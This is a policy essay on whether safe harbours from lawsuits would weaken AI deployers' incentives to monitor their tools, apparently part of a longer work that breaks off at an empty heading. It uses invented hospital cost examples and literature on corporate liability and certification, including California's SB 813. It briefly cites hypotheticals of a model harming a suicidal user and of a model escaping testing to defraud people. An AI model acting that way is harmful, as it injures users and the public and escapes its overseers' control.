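Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, observes that standard economic models of negligence predict no negligence at all, since under their assumptions taking care always costs less than paying damages for failing to. Courts assume that negligence does happen. After a commercial airliner crashes, they let a jury infer negligence from the crash itself, even if the aircraft vanished without trace, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). They are slower to do this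 for small private planes. The reason may be that some precautions are equipment and others are checks that people must carry out. An airline has already bought good aircraft and instruments, so when something still goes wrong, a skipped check is a likely cause.

For an AI deployer, durable precautions include the validation study before launch and the software that keeps logs. Non-durable ones include reading the logs, comparing a sample of outputs with the correct answers, and following up complaints. Legislators will be tempted to make the durable precautions the conditions of a safe harbour, because a deployer can prove them with a certificate or an invoice. If the deployer earns protection at installation, the safe harbour rewards its durable precautions but removes the threat of suits that kept it repeating the non-durable ones. That is a poor trade because the two kinds often work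 only together; logging software, for example, does very little for patients if nobody reads the logs.

### A hospital with and without immunity

In an invented example, a hospital installs an AI tool that flags patients whose condition is getting worse. Each year there is a 20% chance that the tool silently deteriorates, which causes $1,000,000 of harm if nobody catches it. Monitoring costs $60,000 a year and prevents the harm 80% of the time. When harm occurs, it leads to a paid claim for the full loss 40% of the time.

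Under strict liability, the hospital expects to pay 0.2 × 0.4 × $1,000,000, or $80,000, in claims if it does not monitor. If it does monitor, only a fifth of the harm remains, so expected claims fall to $16,000. Monitoring itself costs $60,000, which brings the total to $76,000. Monitoring saves the hospital $4,000, so it monitors.

Suppose the hospital earned immunity by validating the tool at installation. Monitoring still costs $60,000, but not monitoring now costs the hospital nothing, so it stops. Patients then bear the $160,000 of expected harm that monitoring had been preventing (0.2 × 0.8 × $1,000,000).

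| | Expected yearly cost with monitoring | Expected yearly cost without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital under strict liability | $76,000 | $80,000 |
| Hospital under negligence, if courts always spot missing monitoring | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Hospital with immunity earned at installation | $60,000 | $0 |
| Society, counting all harm | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The negligence row is closer to the law that most deployers face. A hospital that monitors properly has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the failures it misses. This gives it a stronger incentive to monitor than strict liability does.

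The $4,000 margin under strict liability is thin. The hospital monitors only if more than 37.5% of harm leads to a paid claim, so a safe harbour could stop it monitoring without granting full immunity. A presumption that reduced that share from 40% to 35% would be enough. But if the share were only 20% without a safe harbour, the hospital would not be monitoring, so immunity would not affect its decision.

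The deployer in the example earns its protection once, whereas the presumption in Colorado's 2024 act depended on yearly checks. Maryland's HB 712 falls in between, because deployers had to keep following a policy they wrote themselves.

### Who makes this argument about AI

Most people who now argue that liability keeps AI companies careful are thinking of developers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main form of liability for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. It does not examine safe harbours for hospitals or landlords, but several of its points apply to them.

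Negligence has no fixed list of duties, so it can reach careless security or risky use inside the company as easily as a bad design. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who takes their own life with information from a model, after the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of distress. He thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out. A hospital that ignored its own tool's warning signs would be in a similar position, though its defence would probably be weaker because it has a much closer relationship with the person harmed.

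Another argument concerns what a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives. Under negligence, the lawyer can say that following or exceeding best practice will help to protect the company in court. Ramakrishnan uses this point against strict liability, under which good practice is no defence. The same point applies to one-off immunity. A lawyer at a hospital with such immunity could cite legal risk as a reason for monitoring only until the day the system was installed.

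Others want stricter liability for developers than Ramakrishnan does. He reports that Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks negligence law fails when a model behaves dangerously in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to release such a model at all. This dispute matters less for deployers, because a hospital whose tool has drifted can nearly always take an obvious precaution, which is to stop using it.

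*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. Its sponsors argue that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill exempts deployers from the new liability but preserves existing claims. A missed diagnosis or a biased tenant screen would fall far below its thresholds.

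The Maryland trial lawyers' testimony against HB 712 is probably the closest anyone has come to making the argument about deployers. The academic case has to be pieced together from work on manufacturers, restaurants and AI laboratories. Its logic applies well to deployers because it doesn't depend on what the firm makes, but that work can't show how large the effect would be for deployers, which depends on how often people harmed by a deployer's AI system sue and win.

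### What the argument assumes

The case for liability requires courts to notice when monitoring is missing. In his 2012 model, Shavell assumes that courts judge care without error, though he does not claim this is realistic. If courts sometimes overlook the missing checks in the hospital example under negligence, the hospital's expected bill for not monitoring is $80,000 multiplied by the chance that the court notices. Once that chance falls below 75%, the bill is less than $60,000 and the hospital stops monitoring, even without a safe harbour.

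A failure to monitor can be hard to detect. A hospital that never sampled its tool's outputs has no record of when they got worse, and the supplier may have replaced the version that did the damage. The claimant must also show that monitoring would have caught the problem in time. Where few hospitals monitor well, a defendant can argue that its own practice was normal.

Courts have some ways around these difficulties. Ramakrishnan notes that they often relax the proof of causation when the usual rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. He also proposes that a clear malfunction by a model should be enough to get a negligence claim against its developer to a jury, much as a plane crash is. This proposal would help least with the failures monitoring is meant to find. A chatbot that encourages suicide has plainly malfunctioned, but when a sepsis model that used to miss 20% of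 cases starts missing 30%, each miss looks like ordinary bad luck.

Suits also encourage monitoring only if the deployer expects to pay for the harm. A clinic with only $500,000 to lose would face an expected bill of $40,000 for not monitoring, which is less than monitoring costs. Insurance weakens the incentive too, unless insurers charge more to hospitals that do not check their tools. When an employer's or landlord's rejected applicants never learn that an AI system assessed them, Shavell's 1983 model implies that suits may add nothing to regulation. If so, a safe harbour from suits would not reduce monitoring. The argument is therefore strongest for hospitals and other deployers whose victims know they have been hurt and can find a lawyer.

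Finally, the argument assumes that reputation and conscience are weak substitutes for suits. Doctors do not want to harm patients, and a hospital known for a dangerous AI tool will lose some patients. In the example, monitoring prevents an average of 0.16 failures a year, so an immune hospital would still monitor if each missed failure cost it more than $375,000 in lost business and other private losses. A scandal could plausibly cost that much, but silent failures seldom become scandals. If the public heard about only 40% of failures, each publicised failure would have to cost the hospital about $940,000 to justify monitoring.

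Lawsuits are also one way the public learns what companies have done. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose, and points out that claimants' lawyers who must prove fault have a reason to investigate and publicise what a company did. Immunity would remove the damages, leaving reputation as a deployer's main reason to keep watching for harm. But it would also end much of the lawyers' investigation, so the deployer's reputation would be at less risk.

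## The case that fear of suits discourages looking for harm

Much of the evidence against a deployer comes from its own files, because a claimant in an American court can usually make the defendant hand over relevant documents before trial. A hospital that tests its sepsis model every quarter will have some results showing that the model missed patients, while a hospital that never tests its model will have none. If the same kind of error kills a patient at each hospital, the family suing the one that tested its model may have the easier case.

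A cautious lawyer might advise a hospital to test less or write less down, because the results could be used against it in court. Many states let hospitals keep some internal reviews of medical errors out of court, but employers, banks and landlords mostly have to rely on the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice. On this view, a safe harbour could increase monitoring by letting deployers look for harm without producing evidence against themselves.

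### How liability can reduce monitoring

The fullest version of this argument comes from research on corporate crime. An American company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, even if they broke company rules. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff, even if the fine is large, because prosecutors can use what the company learns to convict it.

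*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) separates two effects of a company monitoring its employees. Employees who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes, so the company pays for fewer (the deterrent effect). But monitoring also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the crimes that still happen, because they can subpoena the company's records or an employee may come forward (the liability enhancement effect). If liability enhancement outweighs deterrence, the company does best by not monitoring at all.

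In their example, five employees commit a wrong if the company does not monitor, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine discourages monitoring more, because monitoring adds $500,000 to the company's expected fines when each fine is $1 million and $5 million when each is $10 million.

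Arlen and Kraakman's main example is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they can also be used as evidence against the firm. The US government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own documents and taped calls in its case against the firm.

Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, extends the argument from crimes to civil suits over harms that are hard to detect without the firm's help. He also describes work by the economists Chu and Qian on firms that are liable only if an employee was negligent, and so have a strong reason to withhold what they know about the employee. A hospital might be in this position if only its own logs showed that a nurse had dismissed a correct alert.

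The argument is stronger for AI systems than for employees in one respect, because the deployer often holds nearly all the evidence. It is weaker in another, because monitoring an AI system can stop harm directly. A hospital that finds a fault in its sepsis model in the first month can switch the model off and avoid eleven more months of missed cases, even though checking the model does not make it behave better. Most tests for drift allow this kind of early correction. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge in a footnote that early detection can give even a strictly liable firm a reason to monitor, if it stops an employee from committing further frauds. The risk of creating evidence for a lawsuit is probably a bigger problem for audits of past decisions, such as a landlord's check on whether last year's screening rejected too many applicants from one ethnic group. The landlord can use the results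 to change the system for next year's applicants, but last year's applicants could use them as evidence in a suit.

### When ignorance is a defence

Records matter even more under rules that punish only people who actually knew about a problem. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) examines such a rule for company directors in Delaware, whose corporate law governs many large American companies. Directors who learn that their company is breaking the law must stop it, and can be personally liable for the company's losses if they knowingly let it continue. If the misconduct is profitable, directors can benefit the company by setting up reporting systems that leave them unaware of it.

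Arlen would require a company to tell its directors about any misconduct it detects. She points out that directors might respond by having the company detect less, so she would also require them to make a good-faith effort to detect misconduct.

Colorado's cure period and the RISE Act's deadline for updating documents have a similar weakness, since both depend partly on what the company knows. So would a safe harbour that covered everything except harm the deployer knew about. Few people want to protect a hospital that ignored a known fault, but with this exception a hospital could keep its protection by staying ignorant, unless the safe harbour also required it to look for faults.

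### Preventing wrongs and finding them

Arlen and Kraakman's solution depends on distinguishing preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as better security at a drug warehouse or bonuses that do not depend on short-term profits, make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without changing the chance that the authorities discover it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make discovery more likely.

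Strict liability works well for preventive measures. A company that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the precautions that reduce its total costs, and it knows its own business better than a court does. Strict liability also spares judges from having to decide questions they would struggle with, such as whether a particular bonus scheme had encouraged fraud.

Policing measures are different because of the liability enhancement effect. Even when monitoring reduces a company's expected fines, the company gains less from it than society does. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring prevents three of five wrongs but raises the probability of detection from 1/5 to 1/3, so the company's expected liability falls only from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. A larger fine could make up the difference, but it would also make the company spend too much on prevention and produce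 too little. A single fixed fine therefore cannot give the right incentives for monitoring, prevention and production all at once.

A hospital's preventive measures would include choosing a model that its developer had tested on similar patients, or requiring a doctor to confirm each recommendation. Policing measures would include sampling outputs and following up complaints. The categories overlap, because a drift test both records past errors and helps to prevent future ones.

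An alternative, which Arlen and Kraakman call duty-based liability, is to make the company liable only if it failed in a duty to monitor, investigate and report. A company that has done its duty pays nothing for the wrongs it uncovers, so it has no reason to avoid finding them. The duty also gives employees reason to believe that the company is monitoring them. Brokers who cannot tell whether anybody listens to the tapes may suspect that the company saves money by not listening, and under strict liability they would often be right.

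The drawback is that the company doesn't pay for harm that remains after proper monitoring, so it may do too much of a harmful activity. Suppose a hospital is considering using an AI tool on another ward. The tool would save $90,000 a year in staff time and cost $60,000 a year to monitor. Even with monitoring, it would cause patients $40,000 a year of harm. Under a pure duty, the hospital installs the tool because it gains $30,000 a year, although the hospital and patients together lose $10,000 a year.

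### High penalties, reduced for firms that look

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour combining strict liability with a duty. A company would pay for every detected wrong, but it would pay much less if it had monitored properly and reported what it found. They set the residual liability, the amount that even a careful company still pays, at:

**residual liability = h / p**

Here h is the harm to other people and p is the probability of detection when the company monitors properly. If p is 1/2, the company pays for only half of its wrongs, so each penalty must be twice the harm if the company is to bear its full expected cost. Bearing that cost gives the company a reason to take precautions that no monitoring duty covers, and to avoid activities that do more harm than good.

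The penalty for companies that fail in their duties must be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. In the example with five wrongs, suppose each wrong does $100,000 of harm and monitoring costs $50,000. A company that monitors pays $200,000 for each detected wrong and expects one and a half of them, so it expects to pay $350,000 in total, including the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects one detected wrong, so its penalty for that wrong must be at least $350,000. The penalty must also make companies prefer reporting a wrong to hiding it. If the authorities would discover a hidden wrong 80% of the time, $250,000 would be enough to do this, so a $350,000 penalty meets both conditions.

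To make these calculations, a court must estimate how likely the wrong was to be detected. Arlen and Kraakman admit this is difficult, because a wrong that has been detected can seem in hindsight as if it was bound to be. They are more confident that courts can tell whether a company did its duty.

Small discounts on fines may not persuade companies to report their own crimes. Arlen and Kraakman criticise the US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, which reduce criminal fines for companies that have effective compliance programmes or report their own crimes. A large company that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might get only half off its fine, so it would have a reason to report only if it thought the government had at least a 50% chance of finding out anyway. Arlen and Kraakman also warn against all-or-nothing discounts, because a company that fears a court will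 judge its report too late may decide not to monitor either. They would often give partial credit separately for each duty, such as monitoring or reporting.

### Why not full immunity?

Even if penalties discourage companies from looking for harm, Arlen and Kraakman oppose abolishing them for companies that look, because a company with no residual liability has too little reason to take other precautions or limit harmful activities. They also object to protecting the records instead of the company, as at least eighteen states had by then done with a privilege that generally kept environmental audit reports out of legal proceedings.

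Such a privilege can shield the employees responsible and make the government spend money rediscovering what the company already knows. Because the government then catches fewer companies, the penalty for those it does catch has to be higher, perhaps higher than they can pay. A privilege also removes one reason for a company to avoid looking for harm, but doesn't give it a reason to look. Use immunity would let prosecutors use a company's information against its employees but not against the company. This would avoid some of these problems, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust prosecutors to ignore what they had been told.

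Another drawback of a privilege for AI monitoring records is that it could keep evidence from injured patients. The hospital's own test results may be the only way for a patient harmed by a diagnostic model to prove that the model was failing. Reducing damages for hospitals that monitor their models and disclose the results would leave the patient with both the evidence and a claim.

### The hospital example with records

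In the invented hospital example, a strictly liable hospital chose to monitor because its total yearly cost was $76,000 with monitoring and $80,000 without it. Those figures assumed that 40% of harm led to a paid claim, whether or not the hospital monitored. If monitoring records raised that share to 90% for the harm that monitoring fails to prevent, which averages $40,000 a year, the hospital would expect to pay $36,000 in claims. Adding the $60,000 cost of monitoring brings the total to $96,000, which is more than the $80,000 cost of not monitoring, so the hospital would stop.

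The law could fix this by reducing damages to 40% of the usual amount for hospitals that monitor and report what they find. Expected claims would then fall to $14,400 and the total cost to $74,400, so the hospital would monitor again.

| | Expected yearly cost with monitoring | Expected yearly cost without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Records do not affect claims | $76,000 | $80,000 |
| Records raise the chance of a paid claim to 90% | $96,000 | $80,000 |
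| The same, with damages cut to 40% for hospitals that monitor and report | $74,400 | $80,000 |
| The same, with penalties set by Arlen and Kraakman's method | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Patients as a group gain from the reduction in damages. Without monitoring, they suffer $200,000 of harm a year and recover $80,000, leaving $120,000 uncompensated. With monitoring and reduced damages, only $25,600 is uncompensated. The patients whom the tool still harms recover 36% of their losses on average, only slightly less than the 40% before, because more of them receive something.

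Arlen and Kraakman's method would instead raise the cost of not monitoring. A hospital that monitored would pay about $1.1 million for each failure that led to a claim ($1 million divided by 0.9), and one that did not would pay $2.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.4). Each hospital's expected costs would then match the full costs to society. But ordinary damages only compensate victims, so the law would have to add a fine or punitive damages. A small clinic also could not pay $2.5 million.

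The argument depends heavily on the made-up 90% figure, because the hospital stops monitoring only if records raise the chance of a paid claim above 50%. Records can also help the defence, for instance by showing that the hospital tested the model a week before the error and found nothing wrong. American hospitals did more testing for accuracy and bias in 2024 than in 2023 without any general shield from suits, so fear of creating evidence is evidently not stopping most of them from testing. It could still affect what they test for and what they write down.

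### The version for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its glossary describes safe harbours modelled on rules in other fields. Under these, an organisation can get reduced penalties or immunity if it finds violations through systematic auditing, discloses them promptly and corrects them. Some serious cases and cases of bad faith would not qualify.

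Brundage and colleagues take no side on liability shields for AI developers, but they warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would make things worse for almost everyone. They recommend narrower safe harbours for auditors and good-faith safety researchers. An auditor usually has far less money than the company it examines, and may fear that the company will sue over a critical report. It might then refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. The proposed protection would depend on following established practices, such as responsible disclosure, and would still leave victims with someone to sue.

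The model in their glossary would suit deployers better than some existing AI laws do, because it requires the organisation to correct what it finds, which the Texas defence, read literally, does not. The model doesn't specify whether the reward is a smaller penalty or full immunity, but Arlen and Kraakman's reasons for preferring a smaller penalty also apply to hospitals and landlords. Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A deployer's legal protection should lapse at the same time. Otherwise, a hospital could keep using an audit of a model it had since replaced to claim protection.

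### Can courts treat not looking as negligence?

The main reply to the argument about records is that most deployers face negligence claims, where ignorance is usually no excuse. The hospital without a file of test results then looks careless. Kraakman calls liability for failing to monitor reasonably a "natural solution" to the problem. In the hospital example, monitoring under negligence still costs less than not monitoring, however many records the hospital keeps, because a careful hospital owes nothing for the failures it misses.

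Arlen and Kraakman argue that courts can apply such a rule without calculating the ideal amount of monitoring. A court need only decide whether some further check would have prevented more harm than it cost, which is often obvious. Arlen is more sceptical about judging whether a whole compliance programme was good enough, because the right measures vary between firms and judges know how things turned out. But she thinks courts can check whether directors set up systems to bring them information and paid attention to it. In a case about a sepsis model, a court could find out whether anybody had compared the model's outputs with later diagnoses and who had received the results. The court would find it much harder to decide whether the hospital should have tested monthly instead of quarterly, or how big a fall in accuracy should have made it act.

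The reply works if courts usually notice missing monitoring and rarely penalise hospitals that monitor carefully. Suppose courts notice missing monitoring 90% of the time, so that not monitoring costs the hospital $72,000 a year instead of $80,000. If courts also wrongly blame careful hospitals, using test results that look like clear warnings only in hindsight, monitoring costs $60,000 plus the claims the hospital loses. If more than 30% of the harm that monitoring fails to prevent leads to such a claim, the hospital saves money by not monitoring. A safe harbour for careful monitoring could help by clarifying in advance what counts as careful.

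Negligence law helps less where liability does not depend on care. An employer whose hiring model rejects too many women may be liable under American discrimination law even if it tested the model thoroughly, and its own test results could be the best evidence against it. If it never runs the test, the rejected applicants may never learn that they have a claim, in which case no court will ask why the employer did not test. Reducing damages for employers that test would do little to change this, because an employer that expects no suits has little to gain from lower damages. It would need some other reason to test, such as a regulator that could demand the results.

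## The case for leaving safety to regulators and certifiers

An employer that expects no lawsuits over its hiring tool loses little by never testing it. People who favour regulators or certifiers see this as a reason for an expert body to set safety requirements and check that systems keep meeting them. Many also want firms that satisfy this body to be shielded from lawsuits, because they think courts judge safety badly.

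A regulator deciding whether to approve a diagnostic tool can count both the patients whose illness it would catch and those it would miss. But a jury hears from one patient the tool missed, while the patients it helped have no reason to come to court. The Supreme Court relied partly on this contrast in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which barred many suits over medical devices that federal regulators had approved.

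In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, on whatever topics the cases raised. Juries give very different awards for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, he writes, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments struggling to afford insurance, or to get it at all.

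### When mistaken verdicts keep useful tools away

Two economists, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, build a model around this complaint. Each firm decides whether to start an activity and whether to take a precaution. For unsafe firms the precaution is worth its cost, and for safe firms it would prevent nothing. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took the precaution, but it sometimes mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one. A safe firm that skipped the useless precaution therefore expects to pay:

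**expected liability = p × ε × d**

Here p is the probability of an accident, ε is the chance that the court makes this mistake, and d is the damages. The firm goes ahead only if it gains more than the expected damages, pεd. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that firms keep only part of the value they create, as when a new drug is worth far more to patients than to its maker. A firm may then give up an activity that would have done much more good than harm.

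Suppose an AI tool would bring a hospital and its patients $250,000 of benefits a year, of which the hospital keeps $10,000. The tool suits this hospital's patients, but each year there is still a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000,000 of harm and that no precaution would prevent. On average, society gains $150,000 a year if the hospital installs the tool. But if courts wrongly blame the hospital after 25% of accidents, it expects to pay $25,000 a year in damages, so it does without. (An extra safeguard would satisfy any court, but it costs $100,000.)

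A regulator can help by examining hospitals in advance and certifying those where the tool suits the patients. If the regulator never made mistakes, the law could make certified hospitals immune from liability. But suppose it sometimes certifies a hospital where the tool suits the patients badly and the chance of an accident is 30%. The expected harm there is $300,000, more than the tool is worth. Courts correctly blame this hospital after 75% of accidents.

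| Damages a certified hospital faces | Hospital where the tool suits patients | Hospital certified by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | Expects to pay $25,000; does not install | Expects to pay $225,000; does not install |
| $300,000 | Expects to pay $7,500; installs | Expects to pay $67,500; does not install |
| None | Pays nothing; installs | Pays nothing; installs, and society loses $50,000 a year |

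Reduced damages work best in this example. If the tool's total benefits were $350,000, immunity would be better, because even the hospital certified by mistake would do more good than harm by using it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find more generally that full immunity makes sense only for activities so valuable that society should want them even from negligent firms. They suggest that vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill might qualify, see no justification for immunity in aircraft maintenance, and conclude that preemption "should be quite rare". Their argument for a compliance defence therefore mostly supports smaller damages.

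This case is stronger for some deployers than for others. Most of the benefit of a good sepsis tool goes to patients rather than the hospital, while a landlord keeps most of the benefit of a tenant-screening tool, so mistaken verdicts are less likely to deter landlords from using tools worth having. The case also depends on regulators judging more accurately than courts. In the model, regulators working alone never do better than courts working alone if both make the same mistakes.

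Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model includes no monitoring, because each firm chooses its precaution once, at the start. But a hospital's patients and tools change, so the longer a certificate lasts, the more often it will be wrong. By their own reasoning, that weakens the case for immunity.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would have private organisations do most of the expert work. A government commission would license certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. The scheme is voluntary and covers developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort suits over harm that others caused by misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards.

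Ball also offers weaker versions. One could give developers full protection only for incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, they would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Another version could replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption covering every tort claim, though he expects that some developers would then decline to join.

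He compares AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks a company that supplies general intelligence could foresee almost any misuse, so a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse would have no clear limit. He would not protect a developer whose own model escaped from testing and defrauded people, and he leaves civil rights and consumer protection law in force. He says certifiers could take on algorithmic bias, but only if the law also protected certified developers from discrimination claims.

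The framework does not protect deployers. Ball expects tort law to keep a positive role in AI, especially where people deploy and use it.

### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 started out broader. In March 2025 the bill offered an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee interprets this defence as protecting everyone involved, including deployers, unless their misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework.

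The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving application, sends its cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. According to the analysis, deployers would also have an incentive "not to examine the potential dangers" of a certified system, because a deployer that did not know about the dangers could not have caused harm intentionally.

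The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers only. Later amendments removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which nobody has to hire. An audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over the development, modification or use of an AI system. That is close to the ordinary American rule on regulatory compliance, so the act should do little to weaken a deployer's reasons to keep watching for harm.

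### What would change for deployers

Ball's framework would shift some claims from developers to deployers. If a clinic used a general chatbot for a kind of diagnosis that the developer had warned against, an injured patient could sue only the clinic. The clinic would then have more reason to check the chatbot's answers.

Ball himself has worried about this division of risk. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asks whether users with little technical expertise should bear all of it. He sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate a contract between developer and customer that divides the risk according to the use. The developer might accept much less of the risk from a hospital than from a florist, which would leave the hospital with most of the liability and most of the incentive to monitor.

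Ball's reasons do not justify the much larger step of protecting deployers as well. He focuses on frontier developers partly because they are few and therefore easier to oversee. Hospitals, employers, banks and landlords are far more numerous, and each uses its tools differently. The telephone comparison also fails, because a hospital chooses what to do with a tool's output, while a phone company has no say in what its callers do. A certifier that examined a sepsis model at the developer's offices would not learn whether nurses in a particular ward had stopped reading its alerts.

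### Who watches after certification

A certifier that can withdraw its approval gives a firm a continuing reason to meet the standard. The first version of SB 813 strengthened this incentive by making the defence depend on certification at the time of the injury and requiring certifiers to specify which updates would need a new certificate. But audits are infrequent. If a fault begins at a random point between yearly audits, it will run for six months on average before the next one. Under the bipartisan federal draft of June 2026, licensed verifiers would assess large frontier developers twice a year, which would cut the average to three months.

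Certifiers may also be lenient with the firms that pay them. The Senate committee's analysis predicted that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. To deter this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from all of its clients at once. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might well hesitate to use it against a certifier whose other clients had done nothing wrong. California's new law lets verifiers charge the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. That condition helps, but a verifier that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient.

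There may not be enough good auditors either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups describe the current AI auditing system as "virtually non-existent". The groups had an interest in saying this because they were opposing another auditing bill, but the committee agreed that the lack of a framework for auditors was the main obstacle. The Chamber also argued that the seven-member commission proposed in a later version of SB 813 could not know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field to judge standards for all of them. The final act has no such commission, but any regulator of deployers would face the same difficulty. This matters because Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for regulators depends on the regulators' expertise.

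Regulators can require firms to report harm, as the EU's AI Act eventually will for deployers of high-risk systems. But deployers can only report harm they notice, so if protection from lawsuits has removed their reason to look, the regulator will receive fewer reports. A better rule would make deployers submit specified test results on fixed dates, whether or not they thought anything had gone wrong. The regulator would still need staff to read the results. The first version of SB 813 did not specify how the attorney general would monitor certifiers, beyond receiving their annual reports and self-audits.

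### Insurers and customers

Insurers can push hospitals to test their tools by charging less to those that do and refusing to cover those that do not. But they have a financial reason to do so only while somebody can sue the hospitals, because immunity would end the claims that insurers pay. Insurance can therefore strengthen the effect of residual liability but cannot replace it.

In 2026 insurers were still deciding whether to cover AI risks. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found that American insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage,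 and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability cover. It may not affect a hospital's sepsis model, because such models are usually predictive rather than generative and hospitals generally insure against malpractice separately. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

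Excluding AI harm from an insurance policy can strengthen a deployer's reason to monitor, since the deployer has to pay for any harm itself. But if the deployer is a small clinic that can't pay, the exclusion can leave victims without compensation. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, argued in October that broad exclusions would cause confusion, and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). With so few claims, insurers have little evidence of how much to lower the premium of a deployer that tests for drift every quarter.

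Customers may put more pressure on developers to be careful than on deployers. Ball thinks certification could be worth more to a developer than avoiding a fine, because large companies in regulated industries will want to buy from suppliers they trust. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy uncertified tools. The people deployers use AI on have less power. Job applicants rarely know which employers have faulty screening software, and a tenant who needs a flat next week will probably accept whatever screening the landlord uses.

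### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also uncover harm that regulators have missed. In *Preemption and Regulatory Failure*, the law professor David Vladeck points out that Congress passed its main medical device law after product liability suits brought several notorious failures to light. He argues that the threat of liability disciplines companies in a way that regulation cannot, and that until recently the Food and Drug Administration itself acknowledged that it could not keep devices safe enough alone.

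Ball would probably reply that most suits end in settlement or dismissal, so courts establish the facts in very few of them. That is a fair criticism of trials as a source of precedent, but lawyers can get a company's documents without a trial, and a cluster of similar complaints can alert a regulator even if every case settles. Confidential settlements limit how much the public learns. Still, patients can sue without the deployer's cooperation, whereas an incident report depends on the deployer noticing the harm and choosing to disclose it.

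## Do makers and users act differently when suits are barred? Medical devices, small aircraft and military hospitals

The arguments so far assume that removing the threat of a lawsuit changes how people behave. A sceptic could reply that hospitals and manufacturers already answer to inspectors, insurers, customers and their own staff, and that a suit that might arrive in five years may have little effect on what they do now. Even if behaviour does change, it may not be the behaviour of the party the law protects. A law that shields the maker of a device from suits could leave the maker as careful as before but make doctors wary of the device, because they would be the only people left to sue.

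Economists can test these possibilities where the law has barred suits over some products or patients but not others, as American law has for high-risk medical devices, old small aircraft and soldiers treated in military hospitals. Nobody has yet been able to run such a test on AI deployers.

### Approved devices and cleared devices

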